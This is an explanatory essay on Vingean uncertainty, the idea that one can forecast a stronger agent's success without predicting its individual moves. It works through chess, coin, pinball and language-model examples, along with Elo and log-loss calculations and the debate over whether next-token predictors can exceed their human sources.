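# Vingean uncertainty: predicting that a stronger agent will win without predicting its moves

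## Knowing who will win without knowing the moves

Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of a smarter agent's exact actions but more sure of their result. An agent here is anything that picks actions to reach a goal, such as a person or a chess program. In the usual example, a club player facing a world chess champion can be almost certain of losing before the game starts, yet at most points has little idea which piece the champion will move next. The idea comes from writing about advanced AI, where people have to reason about systems that may outdo them. It also matters for how developers build AI systems today, because many begin as models that learn to predict, one step at a time, what capable people wrote or did.

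The best-known statement of the puzzle is *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky is weak at chess, so he can only guess the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, by looking for the best move he can find himself. He would guess the next move of "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster with no hope of the title, in the same way and arrive at the same guess. He then asks what he expects to see, if he believes that Kasparov is the better player, that he would not expect otherwise.

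Yudkowsky answers with a prediction about how the game ends. If Kasparov plays Mr. G, he expects the final position to belong to the class of positions that are wins for Kasparov, counting resignation as a move into a lost position. The more probability he puts on that class, as against draws and wins for Mr. G, the better he thinks Kasparov is. The class is vague because it includes a vast number of positions that may look nothing like one another. But a vast number of other positions would refute the prediction, so the belief has content. Testing it requires the right comparison, though. Yudkowsky's own games against the two men would do little to show which is stronger, since he would presumably lose to both.

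In his second example, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. At each intersection he cannot tell whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight, but he is confident enough of arriving to get into the car. With ten intersections and three equally likely choices at each, he would assign the friend's actual route a probability of 1 in 59,049.

### What the forecast rests on

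People usually predict by starting from the present and running a model forward, as astronomers do with the planets. Sometimes there is a shortcut. If a coin starts heads up and turns over every minute, it will show heads after a hundred minutes, and nobody needs to picture the hundred turns to know it. The same shortcut gives the face at minute 37, however. The passenger's model of the drive is odder, because it gives the end and none of the steps between, and Yudkowsky points out that it does not even need the starting point. It does need three other things:

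- The passenger knows the friend's goal, which is to get him to his flight. A champion who has decided to let a child win will upset the forecast without being any weaker.
- The friend is able, meaning a good enough planner to get there if he wants to.
- The friend knows the city. Yudkowsky treats this as a relation between the friend and the city, and a very abstract one: the passenger can credit the friend with it and not know a single street himself.

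The third condition is that strength is relative to a domain. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a novice who cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but who knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. Here, a stronger agent is one that reaches its goal in a given domain more reliably than the predictor could.

Some of the first readers of the 2008 post found this unremarkable. One pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, yet everybody knows it will end in the hole, and no intelligence is involved. Another replied, rightly it seems, that if you knew the odds of every bounce, you could work out from those odds alone that the ball reaches the bottom, but a list of odds for each of Kasparov's moves would not tell you that he wins unless you also knew that he was trying to.

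A third commenter, arguing from control theory, thought the situation real but ordinary. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature for months, but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The temperature stays steady because the heating responds to whatever would disturb it. In the same way, the friend would take different turns if a road were closed and would still reach the airport. This explains most of what looked strange. Our confidence in the thermostat comes from knowing its mechanism, while our confidence in Kasparov comes from his record of beating strong players, since we know almost nothing about how he does it.

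### Where the name comes from

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, said in Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge* that the first story he wrote that sold was about intelligence amplification, in which a person is linked to a computer so closely that the machine becomes part of the mind. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* reproduces a passage in which he recalls that he never wrote the "important" sequel, about the first amplified human. When he once tried a similar story, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge accepted this and advised writers to keep their supermen offstage, or to show them as children or in disguise. He came to think that the arrival of greater-than-human minds would put the world beyond our understanding.

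Arbital was an online reference site, and Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on AI. Its pages generalize the anecdote into two rules, that fictional characters cannot be much smarter than their authors and that you cannot exactly predict the actions of agents smarter than you. The adjective "Vingean" was in use by January 2015, when MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on "Vingean reflection", the problem of how an agent can reason about future versions of itself that are smarter than it is.

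This section's definition of Vingean uncertainty follows Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* and keeps only part of what Vinge believed. He told Lightspeed that you could explain our century to Mark Twain in a day or two but could never explain it to a goldfish, and that after superhuman intelligence we would be in the goldfish's position. Arbital's page explicitly rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov, could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win and roughly how it went about it.

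### Scoring a forecast

A path is the full sequence of steps that leads to a result. A result is the class of end states that matters, such as "White wins". Comparing someone's uncertainty about the path with their uncertainty about the result requires a common unit.

A forecaster must first be calibrated, meaning that things given probability p happen a share p of the time. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) gives the example of an exam: if you are 90% sure of each answer and score 90%, you are well calibrated, and if you score 50% you are not. Calibration is a weak requirement, because someone who knows only the rules of chess can give each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5% and always be calibrated. Another commenter makes the same point with a coin that you know lands heads 99% of the time. If you give heads and tails 50% each, you will still be calibrated,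 since exactly one of your two predictions comes true on each toss.

Log loss captures what calibration misses. It penalizes a prediction by minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. The penalty is 1 bit for an event given one chance in two, 2 bits for one chance in four, and 6.6 bits for one in a hundred. On the coin that lands heads 99% of the time, the fifty-fifty forecaster's loss is 1 bit per toss. Saying 80% lowers the average loss to 0.34 bits, and saying 99% lowers it to 0.08. Saying 99.99% raises it to 0.13, because the penalty for the rare tails is so large. The average is lowest when the stated probabilities match the real frequencies, so it makes sense to train a predictor on log loss.

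A forecaster's entropy is the average loss they should expect given their own probabilities, and it measures how uncertain they are. Forecasters whose average loss stays above their entropy are overconfident.

For results in games there is a standard source of probabilities, the Elo rating, a number for playing strength from which the expected score between two players is computed. Wise (2021), in *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games*, sets out the derivation. Suppose each player has a strength S, and A beats B with probability S_A/(S_A + S_B). A player who wins three games in four then has three times the other's strength. Strengths multiply as you go up a ladder of players (1, 3, 9, 27), so it is handier to work with their logarithms. Elo's choice was S = 10^(R/400), where R is the rating. Substitute that, write d for A's rating minus B's, and A's expected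 score comes out as

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. The prediction uses only the difference between the players' ratings and no information about their moves.

| Rating gap d | Expected score of the stronger side | Uncertainty about the result, in bits (no draws) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

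An expected score of 0.99 is not quite the same as a 99% chance of winning, because it can mean either 99 wins and one loss in a hundred games or 98 wins and two draws. The formula also assumes that players can be ranked on a single scale of strength, which Wise notes is inaccurate in some important cases.

### Eighty bits against a twelfth of a bit

Suppose the stronger player makes forty moves in a game, and an opponent rated 800 points lower tries to predict them. The opponent doesn't need to guess their own replies. Suppose also that they have 2 bits of uncertainty about each move, as if four moves were equally likely. These are round numbers for illustration. In a real game, the uncertainty would fall to zero whenever the stronger player had only one legal move, and it would rise in open positions.

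The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each taken given the steps before it. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the bits add up: 40 × 2 = 80 bits for the path. That is the uncertainty of a choice among 2^80 equally likely games, or about 1.2 × 10^24. For the result, leaving draws aside, a forecast that is 99% certain carries

0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 ≈ 0.08 bits,

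about a thousandth as much.

The two figures are compatible because many paths share one result. The full record of a game settles who won, but knowing who won leaves the record almost entirely open. Writing H for entropy,

H(path) = H(result) + H(path given the result),

or 80 = 0.08 + 79.92. Nearly all of the opponent's doubt is about which of an enormous number of lost games they are going to lose. The friend's drive works the same way on a smaller scale, since many routes end at the airport.

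This calculation assumes that the opponent's beliefs about single moves and about the result are consistent with a single set of probabilities. A human opponent gets the 99% from the ratings and the 2 bits from looking at the board, and nobody can work through 10^24 games to check whether the two are consistent. They may be inconsistent, since a player that chose its moves at random using the opponent's own probabilities, like RandomBlue in Arbital's thought experiment, would win much less than 99% of the time.

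### Predictors that work one step at a time

The gap between steps and results matters for step-by-step predictors, which are models that give a probability to each possible next step, given the steps so far. Regan (2024) describes one for chess that bases the probability of each legal move on how highly strong chess programs rate it. Other predictors learn their probabilities from game records alone. Developers show the model a position from a real game, score its guess against the move the player made, and adjust the model to reduce the log loss. Training a model to predict, step by step, what a demonstrator does is called imitation training.

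If the records come from master games, the model is learning to predict players who may be far stronger than it is. Language models learn in much the same way from human text, by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Much of that text was written by competent people with a goal. A mathematician wrote the next line of a published proof because it led to the theorem, and a programmer wrote the next line of a working program because it helps the program run. Training penalizes the model for its prediction errors at each step, and no separate term scores whether the whole sequence would have reached its goal.

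Views differ on whether a model that predicts such steps well must also acquire whatever makes the result so reliable. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that it must, because anyone who could say exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue. Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) goes further and presents the unpredictability of smarter systems as an impossibility result. Others hold that a predictor can stay weaker and spread its probabilities over the moves it cannot tell apart, which adds some log loss. A third view is that a model can learn from examples to recognise strong moves without look-ahead, that is, without working out what would follow from each move. If so, it could play well without doing the calculation that produced the moves.

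## Why beliefs about single moves do not add up to the belief about the result

RandomBlue is an imaginary chess player that moves at random, using your own guesses about a stronger player as its odds. The thought experiment on Arbital goes like this:

1. You play Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down a probability for every legal move it could make.
2. Your probabilities are calibrated, which even a beginner can manage.
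3. Someone builds RandomBlue. In each position it takes the probabilities you would write down for Deep Blue and draws its move in those proportions.
4. You play RandomBlue.

On every turn you would assign the same probabilities to both opponents' moves, because RandomBlue picks its moves at random using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's. Yet you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

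In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined sitting in a box, receiving chess positions and assigning probabilities to Kasparov's next move, while a computer drew moves from those probabilities and played them. He wrote that he could easily beat this system, although the real Kasparov would crush him. The system cannot be a better player than Yudkowsky, since it has no chess knowledge except his. He thought it would be far worse, because he would always play the best move he could find and the system would play that move only some of the time. Now and then it would open by moving the pawn in front of the king's knight two squares, which he said Kasparov would never do.

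Some readers objected to that "never". If Yudkowsky is sure that Kasparov would never open that way, he should give the move a probability of zero, and then the system would never play it either. They were right about moves he can rule out, but most of the damage to the system's play comes from moves he can't. If Yudkowsky is calibrated, Kasparov plays one in fifty of the moves to which Yudkowsky gives 2%, and plays it because it is good. The system also plays one in fifty, but picks it at random, so the move is usually one of the forty-nine that Kasparov had a reason to avoid.

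Another reader asked what would happen if Kasparov supplied the probabilities himself, stating for every position how likely he would be to make each move. The reader guessed that the resulting random player would be extremely strong, and wondered whether Kasparov could beat it. Someone who had solved chess could give 100% to a best move every time, and the random player would then be as perfect as its source. Kasparov has not solved chess, so he would probably beat his random version, because it would sometimes choose a bad move. But it would be much stronger than the one using Yudkowsky's probabilities, because Yudkowsky is unsure which moves are good. Kasparov would mostly be unsure of his own next move when two moves looked about equally good to him, and then it hardly matters which one is chosen at random.

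### A game of ten decisions

An invented game makes the difference easier to measure. At each of its ten critical decisions, the player chooses between two moves. One is right and the other loses, though the loss shows only at the end. The strong agent always finds the right move. At each decision you give one move an 80% chance of being right, and you are calibrated, so the move you favour is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that your errors at different decisions are independent.

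Now turn your forecast into a player. A greedy player always makes the move its predictor thinks most likely. It gets through each decision with probability 0.8, so it wins with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. A sampled player, like RandomBlue, draws each move at random from the predictor's probabilities. It can make the right move in two ways:

- Your favourite is right, and the sampled player plays it: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.
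- Your favourite is wrong, and the sampled player plays the other move: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

These add up to 0.68, and 0.68^10 is about 2%. The strong agent wins every time.

The sampled player and the strong agent each depart from your favourite move about twice a game. But the strong agent departs exactly when your favourite is wrong, while the sampled player departs at random. Half of the sampled player's mistakes come from leaving a favourite that was right, and half from sticking to one that was wrong. The greedy player makes only the second kind of mistake.

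The gap narrows as the predictor improves. The table below uses the same game with different levels of confidence, always calibrated.

| Probability on the favourite | Average log loss per decision, in bits | Greedy player wins | Sampled player wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.72 | 11% | 2% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 35% | 14% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 90% | 82% |

Overstating your confidence helps the sampled player but makes your forecast worse. If you say 99% when your favourite is right only 80% of the time, the sampled player's chance of being right at each decision rises from 0.68 to 0.794, and its chance of winning the game rises from 2% to about 10%. But your log loss also rises, from 0.72 to 1.34 bits per decision. The best probabilities for forecasting moves are therefore different from the best ones for sampling them.

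The game exaggerates in some ways, since real chess positions often have several good moves, one mistake does not always lose, and a weak opponent may fail to punish it. But it also understates the sampled player's difficulty, because a real position offers many more than two moves. If you give 80% to your favourite move and 2% to each of ten others, and only one move is right as before, the sampled player's chance of finding it is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.64 + 10 × 0.0004 = 0.644. The sampled player's surprising moves are right only one time in fifty.

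### The forecast hidden in the move probabilities

Probabilities for single moves already imply a forecast of the result, whether or not anybody works it out. Multiplying the move probabilities along a game gives the probability of that game, a step known as the chain rule. Do it for every possible game, add up the games that Deep Blue wins, and you have a probability that Deep Blue wins. (You choose your own replies, so take those as fixed.)

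In the ten-decision game there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible lines, and one of them wins. If your favourite move is right at eight decisions and wrong at two, your probabilities give the winning line a chance of 0.8^8 × 0.2^2, or about 0.7%. Averaged over many games, this chance is 2%, which equals the sampled player's winning rate. The two match because each game the sampled player plays is a random draw from the distribution over whole games that your move probabilities imply. You can therefore estimate the winning chance they imply by letting the sampled player play many games and counting its wins.

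So your move probabilities imply that the strong agent wins about 2% of the time, but you directly believe that it always wins. You can hold both beliefs only because you don't know which line wins. If you worked that out, you would have to give one of them up. You could keep the belief about the result and set the probability of every losing move to zero, but then you would know all ten moves in advance. Or you could keep the 80/20 odds and stop believing that the agent always wins.

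Working out which lines win takes only calculation and no new facts, because the rules of the game settle it. According to Arbital, people remain uncertain because they lack logical omniscience, the ability to see every consequence of what they already know. A computer could go through 1,024 lines in an instant, but nobody can go through all the lines in chess. *Vingean Agency*, a post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, also describes this uncertainty as dependent on the observer. In its example, Alice knows everything Bob knows and more, and Bob can predict that she will get what she wants without knowing how. If Bob becomes smarter than Alice, he can predict her actions as well, and this kind of uncertainty disappears.

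The same gap between single steps and the whole appears in text. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) studies models that predict a document one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. With unlimited computation, predicting each next token perfectly is equivalent to modeling whole documents perfectly, but with limited computation it is not. The paper gives the example of a document that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A writer can easily produce such a sentence by picking two large primes and multiplying them. A predictor that sees only the product has to factor it before it can be confident of the next digit, and computer scientists generally believe that no efficient method can do this for large enough numbers. A reader who trusts the writer can therefore be sure that the factors will be correct but have little idea which digit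 comes next.

### Why scoring one step at a time misses it

Scoring a forecaster on each move does not reveal the contradiction. In the ten-decision game, a scorer shows you the position that the strong agent's real moves have produced, asks for your probabilities, reveals the real move, and then repeats this from the next real position. Your average loss is 0.72 bits per decision, exactly the loss you would expect from your own probabilities, so you look perfectly calibrated throughout. You never have to judge a position that follows a mistake, because the strong agent doesn't make any, and your score doesn't depend on whether a game drawn from your probabilities would have been won.

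The contradiction still leaves room for a better score. Cao and Vempala prove that if some test can tell a model's continuations from real ones, a modified model has a lower loss at predicting the next token. To build the modified model, they go through every continuation of a given length, lower the probability of those that fail the test, and calculate new next-token probabilities from the corrected list. For the factoring sentence, the test could be checking that the factors are prime and multiply to the right number. For the ten-decision game, it would be playing each line to the end to see who won.

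Cao and Vempala's modified model looks ahead, and the time it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the continuation. They think this is unavoidable for problems like factoring. So the 0.72 bits per decision comes from not doing this calculation, and a step-by-step score doesn't show how much calculation it would take to remove those bits.

Researchers can look for a related mismatch in language models by letting a model continue its own text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares, at each step, the model's log loss on the next token of human-written text with its entropy over the next token when it is continuing its own text. The two would be equal on average if the model's probabilities matched those of human text.

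The tests covered models with between about half a billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using Wikipedia passages, short stories and solutions to programming problems. Each model got the first 128 tokens of a real text and continued from there. Its log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, while its entropy on its own text climbed well above that. For Wikipedia and stories, the gap grew about as fast in the large models as in the small ones, but for code it grew more slowly in the larger models. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had reported the same upward drift in earlier models that scored well at predicting one step.

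Cao and colleagues suspect that rare tokens cause the problem. Human text contains so many rare words that a model must give each of them some probability to avoid a huge log loss when one appears. When the model generates text, it sometimes draws one of these words and then has to continue from a context unlike any it learned from. This resembles Yudkowsky's system drawing one of its 2% moves. The usual remedy is to cut off or shrink the small probabilities before drawing, which makes a sampled player more like a greedy one. They report that this improves the text but makes it less varied and raises the log loss, much as overstating your confidence did in the ten-decision game.

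Entropy is only a partial check, however. Rising entropy is a sign that a model has strayed from the kind of text it learned from, but steady entropy does not show that its texts, or its games, end as well as the real ones. In the ten-decision game, your probabilities are 80/20 at every decision, whoever made the earlier moves, so log loss and entropy are both 0.72 bits. The sampled player nevertheless loses 98 games in 100.

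### What a surprising move tells you

Deep Blue and RandomBlue will make moves you thought unlikely about equally often. After such a move by Deep Blue, you should expect the rest of the game to go worse for you than you had thought, but after one by RandomBlue, you should expect to win sooner.

In Arbital's argument, Deep Blue estimates the chance of winning after each move and plays the move with the highest estimate. Suppose you expected it to retreat its queen, but it pushes a pawn on the far side of the board instead. It must have rated the push above the retreat. The retreat may be worse than you thought. But the push also had to beat perhaps thirty other moves, and you are unlikely to have overrated all of them, so it is more likely that the push is better than you thought.

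You also learn about the moves Deep Blue did not play, and should now think less of the queen's retreat. *Vingean Agency* gives a simpler example. Bob knows that Alice wants cheese and that she knows more than he does. When she turns left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left. You learn nothing like this from RandomBlue's moves, because they depend only on your own opinions and chance.

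In the ten-decision game, you give the sampled player a 68% chance of getting through its next decision. That chance rises to 80% if it plays your favourite move and falls to 20% if it plays the other. When the strong agent plays the other move, you learn that your favourite was wrong, but your forecast of the result doesn't change.

Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two you face, and nobody tells you which. Surprising moves don't help you find out, because both opponents depart from your favourite 20% of the time. After all ten decisions you should still think the chances are even, unless you have seen for yourself which moves were right. But if your opponent wins, the probability that it is the strong agent is 1 / (1 + 0.021), or about 98%, and if it loses, it was certainly the sampled player.

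### Efficiency

Believing that your opponent is stronger than you is not enough to conclude that a strange move is good. A player can beat you nearly every time and still have a weakness that you know about, such as a habit of giving away pawns in the endgame. When that player gives away an endgame pawn, you may reasonably think it is a mistake. You can trust a strange move completely only if your opponent makes no such mistakes that you can spot.

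Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls this condition efficiency. An agent is efficient, relative to you and within a domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. It may be wrong about how many hydrogen atoms there are in a star, but you cannot know beforehand that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could have used the same reasoning to correct the estimate. Its plan also achieves at least as much of what it wants as the best plan you can think of.

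The stock market is the model for this. Prices of heavily traded shares are often wrong, in the sense that they later drop sharply. But someone who claims to consistently predict which large American companies' shares will rise or fall by 10% over the next month is almost certainly mistaken. If there were an easy way to do it, other traders would already have used it and moved the prices. So when a theory of the economy implies that large price changes are predictable, it is better to doubt the theory.

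According to Arbital, when a modern chess program makes an odd move, ordinary players should conclude that it is about to do very well or that the move they expected was surprisingly bad. A grandmaster with hours to think may sometimes find a better move than the program did. Deep Blue's history shows how much the right conclusion depends on the observer. It lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996 by four points to two and won the rematch in 1997, when, according to Arbital's *Deep Blue*, it played the first superhuman chess. In 1996 an amateur would have been wise to assume that every odd move by Deep Blue had a good reason behind it, but Kasparov presumably would not have been.

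RandomBlue is not efficient relative to anyone who supplied its odds. In the ten-decision game, you know that it will choose the move you like less about one time in five, and that four in five of those choices will be mistakes. You cannot predict at which decisions it will do so, but at each decision you can say with 80% confidence which move would be a mistake. You cannot identify Deep Blue's mistakes in this way.

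Efficiency is a strong assumption, and people can easily rely on it too much. Arbital gives no example of an agent whose plans are efficient relative to all humans outside very limited domains, and states that corporations do not qualify. Investors can often see a company making an obvious mistake for years, and its share price may jump when it finally fires the chief executive responsible. The forecast that a stronger player will win requires only that the player make fewer serious mistakes than you do, not that it be efficient.

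### Coins and pinballs

One reader of Yudkowsky's airport story pointed out that nothing in it seems to need intelligence. You cannot predict any single toss of a fair coin, but you can be confident that about half of many tosses will be heads. In 100 tosses, the chance of getting between 40 and 60 heads is about 96%. The uncertainty about the sequence of tosses is 100 bits, but the uncertainty about whether the total falls in that range is only about a fifth of a bit. In this respect, a coin looks much like a chess champion, whose win you can predict without predicting the moves.

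You can forecast the total number of heads in 100 coin tosses from the probabilities of the single tosses. You give each toss a one-half chance of heads, multiply to get the probability of each sequence, and add up the probabilities of the sequences with between 40 and 60 heads, which gives 96%. You need no other belief about the coin, and none conflicts with this forecast. You can test whether another process works this way by imagining it replaced with one that draws each step from your own probabilities. Replacing the coin with a random number generator that comes up heads half the time leaves your forecast of the total unchanged, but replacing Deep Blue with RandomBlue, which draws each move from your probabilities for Deep Blue's moves, changes your forecast from losing to winning.

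A variation on the coin objection uses an opponent who plays chess completely at random. You never know the next move, but you are confident that you will win, and each silly move makes you more confident. As with the coin, swapping this player for another random one would not change your forecast. Deep Blue is different because you expect it to win, even though a player who drew moves at random from your predictions for Deep Blue would lose.

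Pinball also passes the coin's test, but its steps are hard to predict for a different reason than those of chess. AI Impacts, a research group, worked through a simplified table with three round disks, no friction and a ball that bounces between them. A small error in where the ball hits a curved disk becomes an error in its direction, which widens as the ball travels. With disks of 2 cm radius at least 5 cm apart, any error in the ball's position grows by a factor of at least 2 × 5 / 2 = 5 at each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom, 10^−10 metres, has grown by a factor of 5^12 to about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so you can no longer predict whether the ball will hit the next one.

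More intelligence would not help anyone predict the later bounces. Someone with better cameras could predict a few more, but nobody could know the ball's starting position much more precisely than the width of an atom, so twelve bounces is the limit for everyone. In chess, the limit depends on who is watching, since another grandmaster may have expected a rook move that a beginner cannot explain.

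A pinball machine with a player, though, starts to resemble Deep Blue. AI Impacts describes how professional players keep the ball away from the parts of the table where it bounces chaotically. They catch it on the flippers and aim it at ramps that score well and send it back. A spectator may not know when a professional will press a button, but can still expect a long game. If a machine instead pressed the buttons at random moments, as often as the spectator expected the professional to, the ball would soon be lost.

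The test gives the same result for a thermostat as for Deep Blue, so it does not pick out intelligence as such. Suppose you know only that the heating in a room runs about a third of the time on winter nights. A device that switched it on at random a third of the time would leave the room too cold on some nights and too hot on others, so you could no longer predict the temperature. But anyone can learn the thermostat's rule and then use a thermometer to predict every switch. Learning that Deep Blue plays the move with the best estimated chance of winning does not let you predict its moves, because you would still have to estimate those chances.

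## The view that predicting the moves takes the agent's own strength

To rate Deep Blue's options as well as Deep Blue does, you would have to judge chess positions as well as it does, and then you could beat the players it beats. Arbital limits Vinge's Principle, its rule that you cannot exactly predict a smarter agent, to domains too complicated for perfect play. The rule doesn't cover noughts and crosses, for example, because a child can learn to play it perfectly, and then no machine can find a better move than the child's.

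### The copying argument

The reasoning behind the principle is short:

1. Suppose that in any position you could name the move Deep Blue would make.
2. Sit down against some opponent. At each turn, work out what Deep Blue would play in that position, and play it.
3. You now make Deep Blue's moves in every position you reach, so you get the results that Deep Blue would get.
4. You are therefore at least as strong as Deep Blue.

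If you are weaker, step 1 must be false, and there are positions in which you cannot predict the stronger player's move. The argument seems sound and doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence. But it shows only that a weaker player must sometimes predict wrongly, and such errors could be quite rare.

A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates why a much weaker player must mispredict some of Deep Blue's moves. Suppose Deep Blue plays an opponent exactly as strong as itself, so it scores 0.5 on average. You are rated 800 points lower, so you would score about 0.01 against the same opponent, whatever method you used. Suppose you copy Deep Blue by always playing the move you predict it would make, and let e be the average share of its moves in these games that you would predict wrongly. Your game stays identical to Deep Blue's until your first wrong prediction. Over forty moves, the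 chance of at least one wrong prediction is at most 40e. Even if every wrong prediction lost the game immediately, you would still score at least 0.5 − 40e. Since you score only 0.01, 40e must be at least 0.49, and e at least 1.2%, or about one move in eighty.

A club player surely misses far more of Deep Blue's moves than that, but the copying argument cannot show this. It does not rule out someone predicting nearly all of a champion's moves and still losing nearly every game to the champion.

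Equal strength does not guarantee good predictions either. Two grandmasters with the same rating will often prefer different moves in the same position, because several moves are about equally good or because their tastes differ. You would need both Kasparov's strength and a detailed knowledge of his habits to predict every one of his moves. Predicting a player exactly is therefore harder than playing as well as that player. Yudkowsky later made the same point about language models.

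Anyone who writes a program that plays superhuman chess gives up the ability to predict its moves unaided. Arbital applies the same principle to agents that design their own successors. The designer has to approve the successor without knowing exactly what it will observe, what state it will be in or what it will do. The designer can only reason in general terms, such as "whatever it observes, it will pick an action that serves the goal".

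### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy's 2019 paper gives the same idea the form of a proof. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. He then argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person.
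2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. That makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition nobody is, so the supposition was false.

Step 3 works only if "accurately predict the decisions" means predicting every decision. Predicting that a superintelligence will answer "4" when asked for two plus two doesn't make you any smarter. The proof therefore shows that each person would predict at least one decision incorrectly, but it gives no reason to think that the decisions we can't predict are the ones we care about most.

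The proof also applies only to exact predictions. Yampolskiy concedes that statistical forecasts can still be better than random, but says that unpredictability limits how good they can get. The proof doesn't establish where that limit lies. He separately offers a rule of thumb that the surprise we should expect is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. He does not derive this rule, and a passage he quotes from Arbital gives a reason to doubt it. An AI that was less competent than a person overall might still keep surprising us by searching a part of the space of options that humans handle badly.

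A reader of Arbital raised a further objection, asking whether a person could work out Deep Blue's exact moves by going through its program with pencil and paper. In theory, a person could. But if a program examines a hundred million positions a second and a person needs one minute for each, the person would need about 190 years to reproduce one second of the program's work. The reader took this to mean that Deep Blue may only be faster than we are, and that the principle holds only under time limits.

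Yampolskiy's appeal to computer science does not remove the difficulty. He cites Rice's theorem, which says that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. He also cites Stephen Wolfram's idea that nobody can predict what some programs will do without running them. Neither rules out running a particular program and looking at its answer.

Arbital's version covers this case by specifying prediction "without machine aid". Anybody with a second computer and a copy of Deep Blue's code can predict every move, but they could also consult that computer while playing, and would then play as well as Deep Blue. The exception is therefore not arbitrary, because the copying argument applies to the predictor together with its aids.

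The argument matters for language models because they have no second computer to consult in ordinary prediction training. A model has to produce its probabilities for each token with a fixed amount of calculation, so if a prediction takes strength, the network itself must have that strength.

### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, set out to refute the common view that language models cannot become smarter than the people who wrote their training text because they learn from that text. (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models.) He asked readers to imagine sitting in a box and putting as much probability as possible on the next word of every text on the internet. He then asked whether the difficulty of that task stops at the level of the smartest person who wrote any of the text.

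He thinks not, because a predictor may need more intelligence than the writer had. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list with three numbers to a line: the product of two primes, the first prime and the second prime. To predict the primes, the predictor has to factor the product, as with Cao and Vempala's sentence. If the primes came first, it would only have to multiply them. The task is hard because of the order of the numbers, and the writer may not have been especially intelligent.

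His other cryptographic example uses a hash function, which quickly turns any text into a string of characters. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from that string. A web page might list hashes, each followed by the text that produced it, and one of those texts might be eight random lower-case letters. A predictor that treats all letters as equally likely would have a loss of 4.7 bits on each, or about 38 bits in all. A predictor that could reverse the hash would have almost no loss, but the person who made the page did not need that ability.

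Most text contains no codes, but much of it reports things that the writer did not have to work out. The results section of a scientific paper records what an experiment showed, and a news story records what happened that day. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an AGI Friday newsletter piece from the summer of 2026, gives an example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which doctors write up patients with a new disease that none of them understands. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctors only have to record it. To predict the word "fever" reliably, a model would need something like a theory of the disease.

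People also spend far longer on a text than a model spends predicting it. Someone may spend an hour on a rap battle or several days on an essay, while GPT-4 has to predict each token in what Yudkowsky guesses to be about 200 sequential steps, depending on how many layers the network has. Several readers replied that people can improvise rap. A better objection is that the limit applies to each token, not to the whole text. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that training adjusts a model's calculations at earlier tokens to be useful at later ones. It gives the example of chess, where working out what comes later helps a model predict the very next move.

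Yudkowsky also points out that training rewards a model for predicting which mistakes people will make. Someone who knew you well enough to predict your mistakes could play you on stage, mistakes included, without being as error-prone as you are. He concludes that the training task can require more ability than the writers have, and he calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the task is harder than being an actual human.

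### The dispute over "harder than being a human"

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied the next day. He agreed that learning to predict internet text doesn't cap a model at human level, but he rejected the comparison with being human. He argued that part of what a brain does is predict its next sensory input and keep the errors small. If there is no limit on how accurate the predictions must be, predicting the activity of the light-sensitive cells in a human eye is as hard as predicting internet text. The eye may eventually look at data from a particle accelerator, as a friend of Kulveit's did while working on the discovery of the Higgs boson, and predicting those data requires physics.

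So in Kulveit's view, comparing two tasks means little until you say how well each must be done. Seeing well enough to live as an ordinary person is clearly easier than predicting the next word almost perfectly, but only because the comparison sets such different standards for the two. If the standards are human performance on the human task and GPT-4's performance on its own task, you can't rank the tasks, since humans and GPT-4 would each fail at the other's. His phone can store a random fifty-thousand-digit number and he can't, but that difference shows very little about either.

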